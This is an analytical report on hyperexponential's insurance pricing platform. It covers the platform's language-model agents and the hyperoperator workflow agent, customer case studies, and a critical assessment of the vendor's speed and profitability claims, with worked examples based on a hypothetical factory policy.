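An underwriter can make a sensible decision about the factory and still harm the insurer's portfolio, for example if the insurer already covers the factory next door. hx launched Portfolio Intelligence in July 2025 to address this problem. Chief product officer Noel Sequeira told Insurance Times (2025) that it would let insurers see how individual transactions affected the whole portfolio, simulate a change in pricing and feed that change back into the pricing engine.

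hx has since widened the product beyond batch rating. Hyperexponential's *Insurance Portfolio Intelligence* says it shows concentration, movements in the loss ratio and changes in rate adequacy during pricing, referral and renewal. Concentration is the share of the book exposed to the same cause of loss. In hyperexponential's *Portfolio & Profitability Management*, the company says that every quote and every sale updates the technical price, rate adequacy, loss ratio and combined ratio.

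The previous section's invented book illustrates the effect. Before the insurer takes on the factory, the book contains a smaller factory in the same industry, an office block and a warehouse, with £45 million of insured value between them. The table uses the original industry factor of 1.20.

| Measure | Without the factory | Factory at £32,400 | Factory at £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total premium | £76,100 | £108,500 | £106,100 |
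| Rate adequacy | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Expected loss ratio | 60% | 62% | 63% |
| Share of insured value in the factory's industry | 27% | 49% | 49% |

The senior underwriter might worry more about the last row than about the discount. Almost half the insured value would be in one industry, and charging more for the factory would not change that. If both factories are beside the same river, one flood could damage £32 million of property. The insurer could take a smaller share of the new factory or buy more reinsurance.

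In a real book of several thousand policies, one factory would barely change the averages. The underwriter would learn more from a narrower view, such as all factories on that river or all discounts given to one broker this quarter.

The loss ratio that changes with each new quote is only a forecast. An insurer should also count quotes separately from policies sold, because quotes that brokers never accept could make the book look larger and more concentrated than it is.

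The platform's portfolio figures are complete only if it holds data on all of the insurer's business. The reinsurer Conduit Re told Insurance Journal (2023) that hx Renew captured the pricing data for everything Conduit underwrote, and that Conduit used the data to report rate changes by class. An insurer that prices factories in hx and warehouses in Excel would have to import the warehouse data before the concentration figures were of much use.

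### hx as the main screen or behind another one

An insurer can make hx the underwriters' main screen or run it "headlessly", where underwriters stay in another workbench and hx supplies the pricing and portfolio data. hx offers a single login for both systems, two-way data flow, and a button that opens the case in hx when the underwriter needs the full rater. Send's connection, described in the previous section, works this way.

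An insurer that keeps its familiar workbench avoids retraining, but it then has two records of the same case. If an underwriter corrects the insured value in that workbench while an actuary has the case open in hx, the insurer needs a rule for which figure to use. If the workbench declines a submission before hx receives it, hx cannot include it in its counts of submissions received and declined.

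Once the customer accepts, the policy administration system has to receive the agreed terms. hx advertises API links to such systems. *hyperexponential*, a partner page on Duck Creek's site, says hx's API connects to Duck Creek systems, but doesn't specify which data is transferred or how much work the connection takes.

Guidewire's planned purchase of hx could link the platform more closely to Guidewire's own core system. *Faster quotes, faster declines?* (Snape, 2026) suggests that the deal could change what happens to a submission before an underwriter sees it. Clearance is one step that could plausibly change. Guidewire's system already holds its customers' current policies, so a direct connection could show that the insurer covers the factory under another name before anyone starts pricing it. Insurers that use Duck Creek, a Guidewire competitor, would want to know whether hx will keep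 supporting their connection equally well after the purchase.

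## What does AI do in the product, and what is left to fixed rules and people?

As a submission moves through the hx platform, language models read the documents, research the customer, draft text and choose the next step. Calculation engines compute the price and apply the insurer's rules. People set limits on what the software may do and decide the cases that fall outside them.

For the factory, a language model reads the engineer's report and records that the building has sprinklers. The engine applies the factor of 0.90 and gets £36,000, as it would every time. An underwriter then decides whether to sell the cover for £32,400, unless the insurer has already written a rule that allows the discount.

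### Why a language model doesn't set the price

Ben-David, hx's senior director of AI, argues in *Why verticalized AI agents won't work in insurance* that an insurer could not accept a 10% error rate in its pricing. Ben-David cites a test called FAITH, in which even leading language models made errors in 10–20% of multi-step calculations on financial tables. These error rates are a weak reason for the design, because models improve quickly and can write a short program to do a calculation.

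A better reason is that the insurer's actuaries chose the industry factor of 1.20, tested the rater and had a colleague approve it. A language model with perfect arithmetic could still use a view of fire risk that nobody at the insurer had agreed to, or might invent one. *Benchmarking agents in insurance underwriting environments* reports a test in which 13 of the most capable models available at the time made up insurance knowledge even when they had tools for looking it up.

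hx's agents therefore call the engine when they need a price. The engine, however, calculates with whatever facts it receives. Take the rule that excludes factories storing lithium batteries, and suppose the engineer's report mentions a charging bay for electric forklifts. The rule is fixed, and a "yes" leads to a decline. But a language model has to turn the sentence about the charging bay into a yes, a no or an "unclear", and that reading settles the case. The insurer could define the field more exactly, for example by stating whether vehicle batteries count. It could also have a person answer the question whenever a report mentions batteries.

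### Where the insurer can move the lines

An insurer can shift work from language models to engines by turning written guidance into rules. If its written guidance is to avoid poorly maintained factories, a person or a language model has to interpret "poorly maintained". If the insurer instead declines any factory whose last fire inspection is more than two years old, an engine can apply the rule. The rule is more consistent but cruder, since the insurer would turn away a well-maintained factory inspected 25 months ago.

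Insurers can also adjust how work is divided between software and people by changing the settings for each stage of a workflow. hyperexponential says these settings can vary by type of risk, line of business and authority level, so an insurer might require review only for factories worth more than £10 million.

| Task | Who does it in hx's design | How the insurer can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Read the engineer's report | Language model | Raise or lower the confidence score below which a person checks |
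| Calculate the technical price | Engine | Release a new version of the rater after a person approves it |
| Check appetite and authority | Engine | Rewrite a rule, or turn a guideline into one |
| Choose the next step | Language model, from the steps the workflow allows | Allow more steps or fewer |
| Agree a discount | Underwriter, within their authority | Write a rule that permits standard discounts without review |
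| Decide an unusual case | Underwriter or senior colleague | Change what counts as unusual |

hx adds some limits on the agents themselves. hyperexponential lists permissions and budgets alongside underwriting authority. It does not define the budgets, but they presumably cap what an agent can spend on outside data and calls to language models. An agent that kept buying flood scores for the same address would then run out of money before it ran up a large bill.

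In *Going all the way*, hx's chief executive and co-founder Amrit Santhirasenan, a former pricing actuary, describes the person in this arrangement as the "underwriter of record", who directs the agents and makes the decisions that need judgement. When nobody opens a case, the underwriters' judgement has to be in the rules they wrote beforehand.

### The specialist agents

hx's earlier AI tools, sold together as hx AI, did narrower jobs. Reinsurance News describes a Data Ingestion Library, with which underwriters previewed and confirmed data before it went into a pricing model, and a Virtual Actuarial Assistant, which suggested code to actuaries as they worked. Agents can carry out more of the task on their own. hx now has agents for ingestion, underwriting and actuarial work.

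Ben-David says the Ingestion Agent cuts the time needed to prepare a submission's data on complex lines of business from hours to as little as five minutes. Five minutes is the best case, and an underwriter who has to check six doubtful values, for example, will need longer.

The Underwriting Agent connects the analysis of a submission to the quote. According to Ben-David, it uses the insurer's own pricing model, not an approximation of it. hx also uses AI to research risks, and its staff showed this research alongside outside data and pricing at the London event in July 2026. For the factory, this research might find a local news report of a small fire last year that the broker didn't mention.

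The news report of the fire would not change the technical price by itself, because the factory rater has no input for news. The underwriter could ask the broker for details, and an actuary using experience rating could add the loss to the customer's claims history. The insurer could also write a rule that refers any case with an undisclosed loss. In each case, a person or a rule decides how much the discovery matters. The agent still has a good deal of influence, because an underwriter is unlikely to ask about a fire that the agent missed.

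The Actuarial Agent works inside hx's code editor. An actuary can give it plain-English instructions or an existing Excel rater, and it generates the data schema, the rating logic and the underwriter's screen. hx also has agents for testing models, and Wilson lists deployment as a task a specialist agent can take on.

Language models come closest to setting prices here, because they write the code that the engine later runs. Suppose an actuary asks for a 15% discount for buildings with both sprinklers and a fire alarm, meaning 15% in total, which would make the factory's technical price £34,000. The agent instead applies the 15% on top of the existing 10% sprinkler discount, so the price is £30,600. The code runs without errors and gives the same wrong price every time. A test would catch the mistake only if someone had worked out the right price separately, so whoever approves the release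 needs to understand the change as well as check that the tests passed.

hx's figures for the time saved are hard to reconcile. When the company launched hx AI, Santhirasenan told Insurance Times that model builds which once took weeks or months could now take minutes. Ben-David claims that the Actuarial Agent speeds up building and refining models by up to ten times, which would reduce a four-week build to two working days. In hyperexponential's *Enterprise Underwriting*, the company also advertises tenfold faster deployment of models for the platform as a whole, so an insurer can't tell how much of the gain comes from AI.

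In July 2026, hyperexponential said that its agents for ingestion, risk assessment, and building and testing models were already in use across its customer base, but it did not say how many customers used each one. The insurer Aviva (2025) announced in July 2025 that its commercial underwriting office would spend six months testing the newly launched Actuarial Agent on tasks such as improving the code of existing models.

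By December, Aviva had also tested the Ingestion Agent and opted in to Triage, Portfolio Intelligence and the Underwriting Agent, according to hyperexponential's *hx expands partnership with Aviva to accelerate its AI-powered underwriting* (2025). The newly chosen tools were still to be deployed, so the announcement is evidence that Aviva tried the first two agents and liked them enough to buy more, but not that its underwriters were already relying on the Underwriting Agent.

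### How hyperoperator connects them

With specialist agents alone, a person still has to move the case from one agent to the next. On 8 July 2026, hx announced hyperoperator, which is designed to do this coordination. An underwriter can start it by forwarding a broker's email, or reach it through hx's app, Microsoft Teams, Slack or a phone.

Ben-David describes an AI agent as a language model with a loop, some tools and some context. In the loop, the model checks the state of the task, picks an action, gets the result and picks again, until it has finished or has to stop. Hyperoperator, as Wilson describes it, fits this description. Its environment is the set of workflows the insurer has built in Workflow Builder, its tools are the calculation engines and specialist agents, and its context includes the insurer's guidelines, past decisions and data on its whole book of business.

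For a new submission from the factory, the loop might run like this:

1. The workflow requires data before anything else, so hyperoperator calls the Ingestion Agent. The agent returns an insured value of £20 million but can't tell whether there are sprinklers.
2. The workflow now allows two actions: search the attachments again, or draft a question to the broker. hyperoperator chooses to search, and finds the sprinklers in an appendix to the engineer's report.
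3. It calls the appetite rules, which the factory passes, and then the rater, which returns £36,000.
4. The workflow requires a person to approve quotes for factories, so hyperoperator prepares the file and stops.

The language model makes a real choice only in the second step. If the insurer allowed just one action at every stage, hyperoperator would work much like conventional automation, though it would be better at reading text. Allowing more actions lets the agent handle more kinds of awkward submission but makes it harder to test every route in advance.

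The context can contain information that no rule covers. Suppose last year's underwriter gave the factory a discount because the owner promised to replace some old wiring by March, and recorded the promise in a note. A rater would not usually have a field for this, but hyperoperator could bring up the note at renewal, when the original underwriter may have moved to another job.

Santhirasenan says each override, exception and outcome adds to an insurer's organisational memory, which stays in the insurer's own system rather than going into an outside company's model. This suggests that the platform stores past decisions and gives the relevant ones to the language model, although hx does not describe the mechanism. Past decisions can then affect what an agent recommends, but the engine's calculations should change only when the insurer changes its rules or releases a new rater.

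### A renewal that goes through and one that stops

hyperoperator has four modes. The first two, straight-through execution and pausing for human review, work like the Workflow Builder settings for a single stage. Wilson says straight-through work can extend all the way to a quote, and gives the example of a renewal with minimal changes, where underwriters have already signed off standard guidance on rate changes.

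Suppose the factory's £32,400 policy comes up for renewal after a year. The insurer currently has a person check every factory quote, so it first has to make an exception for unchanged renewals. Its head of underwriting signs off a rule that raises the renewal premium by 5% if the main facts about the building haven't changed since last year. The 85% referral threshold still applies.

The broker sends the same building values in two hypothetical cases, but the engineer's report is clean in one and records a failed sprinkler inspection in the other.

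| Step | Unchanged factory | Factory with failed sprinklers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the report | Working sprinklers | No working sprinklers |
| Engine calculates the technical price | £36,000 | £40,000 |
| Engine adds 5% to last year's premium | £34,020 | £34,020 |
| Rate adequacy | 94.5% | 85.05% |
| Is adequacy at least 85%? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the main facts unchanged? | Yes | No |
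| Result | hyperoperator sends the quote | hyperoperator stops for an underwriter |

The referral threshold alone would have let both quotes through. The second was stopped only because someone thought to compare this year's facts with last year's. To use straight-through execution safely, the insurer has to define "minimal changes" precisely, including how far the insured value can rise and which changes to the building matter.

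hyperexponential's *The AI agent for underwriting work* promises a further check of every action against the engines, and against limits on the premium, before anything reaches the broker. Premium limits of £25,000 and £50,000 would stop a quote of £3,402 with a missing zero. They would not stop £34,020 for a factory without working sprinklers.

When hyperoperator pauses, it gives the underwriter the extracted data, the price, the relevant appetite rules, the exceptions and information about the rest of the book. The underwriter might offer the policy at £38,000 on condition that the owner repairs the sprinklers within 60 days. That decision depends on whether the owner is likely to make the repairs, and perhaps on a phone call to the broker. An insurer could write a rule for failed sprinklers too, but it would be worth the trouble only if the problem came up fairly often.

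### Questions from underwriters and constant monitoring

In its third mode, hyperoperator answers questions while an underwriter works on a case. Wilson's example questions include what the insurer would have charged for the same risk six months ago and what would happen if the customer paid a larger part of each loss.

An engine can calculate both answers. For the first, hyperoperator can run the version of the rater that was live six months ago. For the second, suppose the rater applies a factor of 0.92 when the factory's excess rises from £50,000 to £100,000. The technical price without sprinklers then falls from £40,000 to £36,800. The language model has to interpret the question and call the right version with the right inputs, but it does not have to estimate the price.

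Another of Wilson's examples is how a submission compares with similar risks on the book. The answer depends on what counts as similar. For the factory, £38,000 might look expensive if hyperoperator compares it with others of the same size, but cheap if the comparison includes only factories without sprinklers. The underwriter should ask which policies are in the comparison before using it to justify a discount.

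In the fourth mode, hyperoperator constantly monitors the book. Suppose underwriters discount factories by an average of 4% in spring and 9% in autumn. The rate adequacy of new business falls from 96% to 91%, but no quote needs a referral because each stays above the 85% threshold. hyperoperator can flag this drift, as well as a build-up of policies exposed to the same cause of loss.

Santhirasenan expects agents to put possible responses next to each warning for managers to choose from. For the discounts, a manager might raise the referral threshold to 90% or accept thinner margins to keep good customers while prices are falling. The insurer also has to choose how large a change should trigger a warning, because managers would soon ignore warnings that came after every one-point fall in adequacy.

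hx's product page divides the agent's work in another way, into scheduled, on-demand and always-on tasks. These labels describe when hyperoperator works, while "straight-through" and "human in the loop" describe how far it can go without a person. The two can combine. hx gives the example of re-pricing a renewal book overnight and drafting terms for underwriters to review in the morning, which is scheduled work with a person in the loop. If the insurer allowed it, hyperoperator could send the simplest of those renewals to brokers before anyone arrived.

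### Other companies' language models

hx uses language models from other companies. Santhirasenan says it runs on the same frontier models as everyone else, compares them on real underwriting tasks and routes work between them. For example, hx could send a simple covering email to a cheap model and a 60-page engineer's report to a stronger one. Santhirasenan considers the models largely interchangeable. hx does not publish its criteria or test results.

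Because of routing, the model that reads the factory's documents could change between renewals. If the report says "wet-pipe system, main hall only", one model might record that the factory has sprinklers, while its replacement might mark the answer as unclear. Tests on the rater would not show this difference, because the rater has not changed. Someone would have to run old submissions with known answers through the new model to find it. Santhirasenan lists evaluations of decision quality among the parts that an underwriting system needs around its language model.

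hx's Decision Trace, which it says logs every action and every call to a model, should help an insurer find out where a wrong value came from. Running the same report through the model again may not reproduce the mistake, so the log may be the only evidence of what happened.

An insurer would also want to know where its customers' documents go. Wilson says hyperoperator runs on the insurer's private cloud (computing resources set aside for that insurer), but does not say whether the outside models run there too. If they don't, the factory's accounts and fire reports would have to leave the private cloud for a model to read them, and the insurer would need to check how long the model's supplier keeps them.

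### The demonstration and the rollout

At the London event, hx showed hyperoperator triaging and pricing a cyber risk from a broker's submission without anyone typing in data. The company said this took less than three minutes, according to a trade press report published the same day, *Hyperexponential launches Hyperoperator to automate commercial P&C underwriting workflows* (Mixides, 2026). Camps describes a 40-minute live session with two cases, one that went straight through and a more complex one that needed deeper analysis and an underwriter's review.

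hx chose the submissions and has not published the documents, the price or how many attempts it made in rehearsal. The three minutes are believable, since language models can read a short submission in seconds and an engine can price many risks in less than a minute. They are not a good guide to how long a broker will wait. If the broker has left out the customer's security arrangements, hyperoperator can ask for them in seconds and then wait two days for an answer. hx also says the platform can take an email all the way to a quote, but the three-minute case, as hx reported it, ended with a price.

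The company's accounts of the rollout differ slightly. In the launch announcement, hx said that hyperoperator would enter a controlled customer rollout "later this year". Camps wrote in a recap of the same event that the rollout was already under way with selected customers and that the demonstration ran in production. The recap may have been written later, or hx may have counted its first trial users differently.

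Hyperexponential says on its sign-up page, *Meet hyperoperator, the AI agent for underwriting work*, that hyperoperator is in controlled rollout to hx customers, and it invites others to ask for a place in an upcoming cohort. It does not say there how many customers are taking part or which of the four modes they use. A customer that uses hyperoperator only to answer questions takes much less risk than one that lets it send quotes.

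## Who uses it, and what results have they reported?

hyperoperator is still in its first rollout, so most of the results customers have reported come from the older pricing engine. At least one of them, the reinsurer Conduit Re, has priced risks with it since 2020.

### The customers

When hyperexponential announced hyperoperator in July 2026, it named nine customers, which fill the first two rows of the table. Two months earlier, its *Customer Stories* had displayed 26 company logos, including those of all nine except Allianz, whose project the company announced in June.

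| Type | Customers | Latest evidence that they are current |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial insurers | Aviva, Allianz, Sompo, HDI, Cincinnati | hx named them in July 2026 |
| Specialty insurers | Beazley, Convex, Markel, Bowhead | hx named them in July 2026 |
| Smaller specialty insurer | Antares | Logo in May 2026 |
| Reinsurer | Conduit Re | Logo in May 2026 |
| Managing general agents | DUAL, RB Jones, Banyan Risk | Logos in May 2026 |

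The types overlap. Convex, for example, also sells reinsurance. The list is also incomplete, since hx said in 2025, in *Drive performance and profit from your most complex lines of business*, that it had more than 40 enterprise customers.

A company's logo doesn't show how much of its business goes through the software. The Cincinnati logo, for example, belongs to Cincinnati Global Underwriting, the Lloyd's business of a much larger American insurer, so it isn't evidence that the parent prices its American policies in hx.

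Some older success stories may describe former customers. hyperexponential's *Helping Rising Edge launch to market with speed, intelligence and confidence* reports that Rising Edge, an MGA, developed its models and opened for business within six months, compared with 12 to 18 months for insurers building from scratch. Rising Edge was not among hx's customer logos in May 2026. It may have left, or hx may have chosen to show other customers.

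### Aviva: 20 models in nine months

Aviva's Global Corporate and Specialty division insures businesses that have a turnover above £250 million or complicated needs. Its actuaries used to maintain 20 rating tools in Excel. Underwriters spent 20 to 30 minutes just opening the software and downloading data from Aviva's systems, according to hyperexponential's *20 models in 9 months*, published in October 2023. Shyam Bhayani, the division's head of pricing, said that Excel "crashes at the worst moment for underwriters".

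Aviva considered building a replacement, then chose hx Renew. The two companies connected it to Aviva's existing workbench and rebuilt the Excel raters in Python, with shared modules for calculations that several raters need. Some of the actuaries had never used Python and started with a two-day course. Bhayani says the team finished all 20 models in nine months, as planned.

hx's summary of the results is more generous than the text below it. The summary gives a 75% cut in the time needed to build a new model, while the text limits this to "certain models". Creating a policy now takes 5 to 10 minutes. hx describes the old time as "up to one hour" in one place and more than an hour in another, and the trade publication Insurance Business repeated the longer version.

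If the old process took an hour, opening the software and fetching data took up to half of it, so the connection to Aviva's systems could account for much of the saving. An insurer whose spreadsheets already load quickly would probably save less. hx also says that Aviva's pricing became more accurate, but gives no measure of accuracy.

Aviva's later decisions are better evidence than the percentages. In 2025 it led hx's trial programme for new AI tools (PropertyCasualty360, 2025), and in December it chose to use more of the platform. It probably would have done neither if the 20 models had proved unreliable.

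### Antares: faster changes to models

Antares also started with slow Excel models, which followed no common standard and gave its underwriters a lot of administrative work. It installed hx Renew with automatic data feeds and a standard data structure for reporting. Its pricing manager, George Murphy, gave the estimate quoted earlier that model changes now take less than a week instead of two to four weeks.

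*Antares achieves faster pricing, risk analysis, and underwriting with hyperexponential*, a summary of hx's 2023 case study, describes this as a fourfold improvement. That fits a change that used to take four weeks, but by the same estimate, one that took two weeks may be only twice as fast.

According to the summary, Antares also saved time equivalent to the work of one full-time employee. This is a modest claim, and an insurer can easily put a price on it, but the effect on staffing costs depends on how many people share the saving. If 20 people each gain two hours a week, they can do more useful work, but Antares can't remove a post from its budget.

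### DUAL: one model for nine offices

DUAL is a managing general agent with 22 offices and more than 70 product lines. Its European project covered financial lines, which include insurance that protects company directors against lawsuits over their decisions.

At DUAL, each product, and in some areas each country, had its own Excel model. Other rating rules were in the policy administration systems, and offshore teams retyped submissions that underwriters had already entered in their spreadsheets. hyperexponential's *DUAL unified pricing across nine offices and 20 territories* quotes Stephan Eberlein, who runs cyber and financial lines in Austria, on how hard it was to see rate adequacy across the portfolio.

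DUAL built a prototype with hx before holding a formal tender. It then replaced nine local models with one, covering nine offices, more than 20 territories and 12 products. DUAL wanted a common core with regional parts on top, so that an actuary could correct a shared formula once without changing the local differences. Eberlein's rater for directors' insurance takes up to 40 inputs, and underwriters use the same workflow for small firms and large corporations.

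hx says DUAL delivered the model a year ahead of schedule and priced around 30,000 policies with it in the first six months. That is about 25 policies per office per working day, so many of them were probably fairly small and standard. DUAL has since built a global cyber model in the same way.

The common model helps DUAL deal with the insurers whose capital it uses, which increasingly want evidence that rates are adequate across the portfolio. DUAL's actuaries used to assemble that evidence from separate spreadsheets. Joel Smith, the head of pricing, says his team also releases small corrections sooner because each new quote automatically uses the latest version of the model. The team now runs batch rating routinely.

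The 30,000 policies show that underwriters use the model heavily. hx gives no figures for DUAL's time to quote, rate adequacy or loss ratio before or after the change. The project also won a Howden Flight Award, but Howden is DUAL's parent company.

### Conduit Re, Banyan Risk and Allianz

Conduit Re has used hx since the reinsurer launched at the end of 2020, so it had no old spreadsheets to replace. It now prices about 85% of its business in hx, according to hyperexponential's *Conduit Re unlocked data-driven pricing decisions and workflow efficiencies with hx*. Conduit connected hx to its policy administration system and to the software that tracks its total exposure, so underwriters no longer retype data between them. It uses the stored prices to set benchmark loss ratios for each class of business. It is unknown how Conduit would have done with other software.

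Banyan Risk, a Bermuda-based MGA with subsidiaries in the United States, Canada and Britain, is also building its systems from scratch. In March 2026, hyperexponential (2026) announced that Banyan would be the first MGA to deploy the full set of hx agents, which then consisted of the Ingestion, Underwriting and Actuarial Agents. Banyan also planned to connect hx to its policy administration system and data warehouse.

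Radhika Tata, Banyan's chief operating officer, said the company needed to add products, teams and countries quickly without losing underwriting discipline. The announcement lists what hx should allow Banyan to do but reports no results. Wells (2026), in *MGA Banyan Risk deploys hx's full agentic underwriting suite*, likewise wrote that hx was "expected" to sit at the core of Banyan's systems. hx later titled its customer story *Banyan Risk deployed agentic underwriting across four markets on hx*, describing the deployment in the past tense. An insurer considering the agents would want to know how many submissions they have handled since March and how often Banyan's underwriters corrected them.

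Allianz Commercial is a much larger customer. In June 2026, hyperexponential (2026) said it had delivered 13 pricing tools there in 13 weeks as part of a multi-year programme. Tim Pitt, Allianz Commercial's chief pricing and portfolio officer, confirmed the number in a statement carried by Reinsurance News.

Allianz's pace of one tool a week is about twice Aviva's. The product may have improved since 2023, or Allianz may have had more people on the project or simpler tools to build. Neither company has published its staff hours, which would allow a better comparison than weeks.

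### Praise without figures

Other customers have praised hx in general terms. Samantha Tanner, chief actuary of the reinsurer SCOR, calls hx Renew a big step forward from spreadsheets that took actuaries a lot of time to maintain. Her comment appears in an undated hyperexponential data sheet, *Transform your pricing with hx Renew*, and SCOR was not among the logos in May 2026. Erdal Atakan, chief information officer of the specialty insurer Inigo, says the software "should enable" Inigo's digital strategy. In hyperexponential's *Take control of your pricing and make better data-driven decisions*, Simon Cooper-Williams of Markel calls the partnership a significant investment in pricing. Atakan and Cooper-Williams were describing what they hoped to gain.

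hx's July 2026 announcement also quotes two people from outside its customer base. Karlyn Carnahan works for Celent, a research firm that analyses insurance technology, so readers could take her comment for a professional rating. She says that most insurers overestimate their progress with AI, and does not assess hx. Marcus Ryu does praise hyperoperator, calling it "compelling". Ryu is a partner at Battery Ventures, an investor in hx, and a co-founder of Guidewire, which agreed to buy hx less than four months later.

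### What does the $75 billion count?

hx often describes its size by the premium its customers handle. The figure has grown quickly, but the wording has changed along the way.

| Date | Annual premium | How hx described it |
|---|---|---|
| Undated data sheet | $37 billion | Premium that insurers trust hx to write |
| 2025 | More than $45 billion | Premium "contracted through" hx Renew |
| March 2026 | More than $60 billion | Premium processed by insurers that trust hx |
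| July 2026 | More than $75 billion | Premium on which insurers trust hx for underwriting decisions |

hx puts the growth from $45 billion to $75 billion at 66% in a year. secwatch.observer's *Guidewire to acquire hyperexponential for $1.7B cash, up to $400M contingent* (2026), a summary of Guidewire's filing with the American financial regulator, repeats the latest figure.

The premium belongs to the insurers. If an underwriter uses hx to sell the factory's policy for £32,400, the whole £32,400 can count towards the total, although hx receives only its subscription fee. The total also doesn't measure how much business hx helped insurers win. An insurer that already collects $5 billion a year in premiums could add $5 billion to the total by moving all its raters to hx, without selling any more policies.

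The changes in wording could also affect the growth rate. Read literally, the March description covers everything those insurers write, including policies they price in Excel, while the 2025 description covers only business that goes through hx Renew. hx may have meant the same thing each time, but it has not published a definition.

Some premium could be counted twice. Suppose an insurer prices the factory in hx and pays a reinsurer £10,000 to take part of the risk. If the reinsurer prices its share in hx too, the two companies' gross premiums add up to £42,400, although the manufacturer paid only £32,400. The same can happen when an MGA and the insurer behind it both use the software. hx does not say whether it removes such overlaps.

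The number is still a useful rough measure of adoption. Double counting alone is unlikely to explain an extra $30 billion in a year when hx also signed up Allianz Commercial.

### How much faster?

hx's most frequent claim is the tenfold gain in speed mentioned in earlier sections. The data sheet adds that customers deploy changes 12 times faster. hx publishes no baseline for either number, such as the old time, the new time, the type of model or the number of customers it measured.

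The customers' own results are smaller than the twelvefold improvement hx reports. Aviva built certain models four times as fast, a 75% saving in time. Antares cut the time for each change from between two and four weeks to less than one week. A twelvefold improvement would have cut a four-week change to less than two working days. hx may be timing only the release of a finished model.

hx also offers a 50% saving on the way to a sale, but it is not clear which part of the process it means. The data sheet gives the saving once for the time from quote to bind (the point at which the insurer is committed to the cover) and once for the time from submission to bind. The 2025 website gives it for the time from submission to quote.

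These differ a great deal in practice. Suppose the insurer takes four days to quote for the factory and the manufacturer takes six days to accept, a step that software can do little to speed up. If the insurer halves its quoting time, the whole process falls from ten days to eight, a 20% reduction.

An insurer could test the speed claims in a few weeks by giving one team the old tools and another team hx, asking both to make the same change to the factory rater, and timing them from the request to the first live quote. The timing should include testing and approval, and the insurer should count the hours worked as well as the days elapsed.

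### Does it make underwriting more profitable?

hx's largest financial claims are about the loss ratio and the combined ratio rather than staff time saved. The table compares these claims with the consultancy BCG's estimate for a related use of AI, managing whole portfolios of policies.

| Source | Improvement | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| hx's data sheet | 3 to 6 points | Combined ratio | "Targeted" |
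| hx's website, 2025 | 2 points | Loss ratio | No method given |
| hx's article on AI agents | 3 to 5 points | Loss ratio | Attributed to insurers that use AI agents |
| BCG | 1% to 2.5% | Combined ratio | Survey of more than 50 executives |

According to the data sheet, hx Renew enables customers "to target" the improvement, so the 3 to 6 points are an aim. Hyperexponential's *Agentic AI in insurance underwriting* says that insurers "are achieving" its figures, but it attributes them to users of agentic AI in general, who may not be hx customers. BCG's numbers are an estimate of potential, which BCG says insurers have not yet fully realised.

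The figures could be consistent with one another, since an insurer that cut its loss ratio by two points and its expense ratio by one would improve its combined ratio by three. But hx has not published results from any named customer to support any of these figures.

Much of hx's sales case depends on these numbers. In its article for actuaries, hyperexponential estimates that an insurer can save $100,000 a year or more by no longer collecting pricing data by hand. That saving is the easiest benefit to check. A three-point improvement in the loss ratio, the hardest benefit to check, would be worth $30 million a year to an insurer with $1 billion of premium, or 300 times as much.

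Some improvement is plausible if the insurer makes fewer mistakes, uses better data or reacts sooner when costs rise. Moving a formula from Excel to Python doesn't by itself improve the forecast, because the factory costs £36,000 in both.

The first section's example, in which higher repair costs raise the factory's correct technical price by 10%, shows roughly how large the last effect could be. Suppose an insurer covers many such factories, their policies renew evenly through the year, and every customer pays the technical price. If the insurer takes three months to release the new rate, a quarter of the policies are sold at the old price, and the loss ratio for the year is 61.4%, instead of the 60% it would be if the rate were released at once.

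Antares saved about three weeks on its slowest changes. By the same calculation, that is worth about 0.3 points, and only in a year when costs jump by 10%. To reach three points or more, an insurer would also have to choose better risks or give fewer unjustified discounts.

### Why the effect is hard to see

The first difficulty is that insurers must wait years for a final loss ratio. Suppose an insurer starts using hx on 1 January 2025. A factory policy it sells that December covers fires until December 2026, and an injured visitor's claim may take several more years to settle. Until then, the 2025 loss ratio is partly an estimate by the insurer's actuaries, some of whom may have built the new raters.

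Luck can also hide a real improvement. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 identical factories that each pay £36,000, for a total premium of £36 million. Each factory has a 2% chance of a fire in a given year, and every fire costs £1.08 million. The insurer should expect 20 fires and a loss ratio of 60%.

In about two years out of three, the insurer will have between 16 and 24 fires, so its loss ratio will fall between 48% and 72%. A three-point improvement is worth £1.08 million, the cost of one fire. By the usual statistical standard, the insurer would need about 160 years of results both before and after the change to be reasonably confident that a three-point difference was real. With 100,000 factories, it would need less than two years on each side, but few insurers cover that many.

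Market prices also affect the loss ratio. If rivals withdraw and the insurer can charge £39,600 for a factory with £21,600 of expected claims, its loss ratio falls from 60% to about 55% for reasons unrelated to the software. If competition pushes the price down to £32,400, the ratio rises to 67%, even if better pricing has prevented a larger rise.

The pricing cycle affects many of hx's customers. BCG (2026) writes that American commercial insurers benefited from a prolonged hard market, a period of high or rising prices, and now face softer conditions. An insurer that bought hx during the hard market would probably have seen its results improve even without it. BCG also expects companies that invested in sophisticated pricing during those years to defend their margins better as prices fall.

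### What a fair comparison would need

A hypothetical insurer could move its offices to hx in stages and compare those that have moved with those still waiting, if both groups sell the same kinds of policy in the same market.

| Offices | Loss ratio before | Loss ratio after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to hx | 66% | 60% | −6 points |
| Still using spreadsheets | 66% | 62% | −4 points |

The loss ratio fell by six points after the insurer installed hx and by four points without it, so the best estimate is that the software lowered the ratio by two points.

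The insurer should choose the first offices by lot, because offices with the most enthusiastic managers might have improved anyway. It should also compare policy years at the same age, since a year looks better before its late claims arrive. Counting only the first £250,000 of each fire loss would reduce the influence of a few very large losses. The insurer would have to report premium and profit alongside the loss ratio, because turning away half its customers could improve the ratio but reduce its profit.

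Most insurers are too small to measure the platform's effect clearly on their own, so hx would need to pool results from many customers, including those that gained nothing. It has a record of their prices, but would need their permission and claims data. Allianz Commercial is still partway through its programme, so it could plan some of the remaining steps as a comparison to measure the platform's effect.

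A quicker test uses old policies whose claims have already settled. The insurer prices them with both the old rater and the new one, then checks which set higher prices for the customers who later had losses. If the actuaries used those claims to build either rater, the test will overstate that rater's accuracy. An insurer could finish this in days, but it would be testing its actuaries' formula, not Hyperexponential's platform, because the same formula would give the same prices in Excel.

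## What can go wrong when agents handle underwriting, and who answers for it?

An insurer can test its rater on old policies, but the test won't show what happens when an agent gives the rater a wrong fact or declines a submission before a person reads it. These failures are hard to spot because the price and the audit trail can both look normal.

### A wrong figure in a correct model

Suppose the schedule of buildings is a poor scan, and a language model reads the factory's insured value as £2 million instead of £20 million. The rater then calculates correctly from the wrong number:

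£2,000,000 × 0.10% × 1.20 × 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = £3,600

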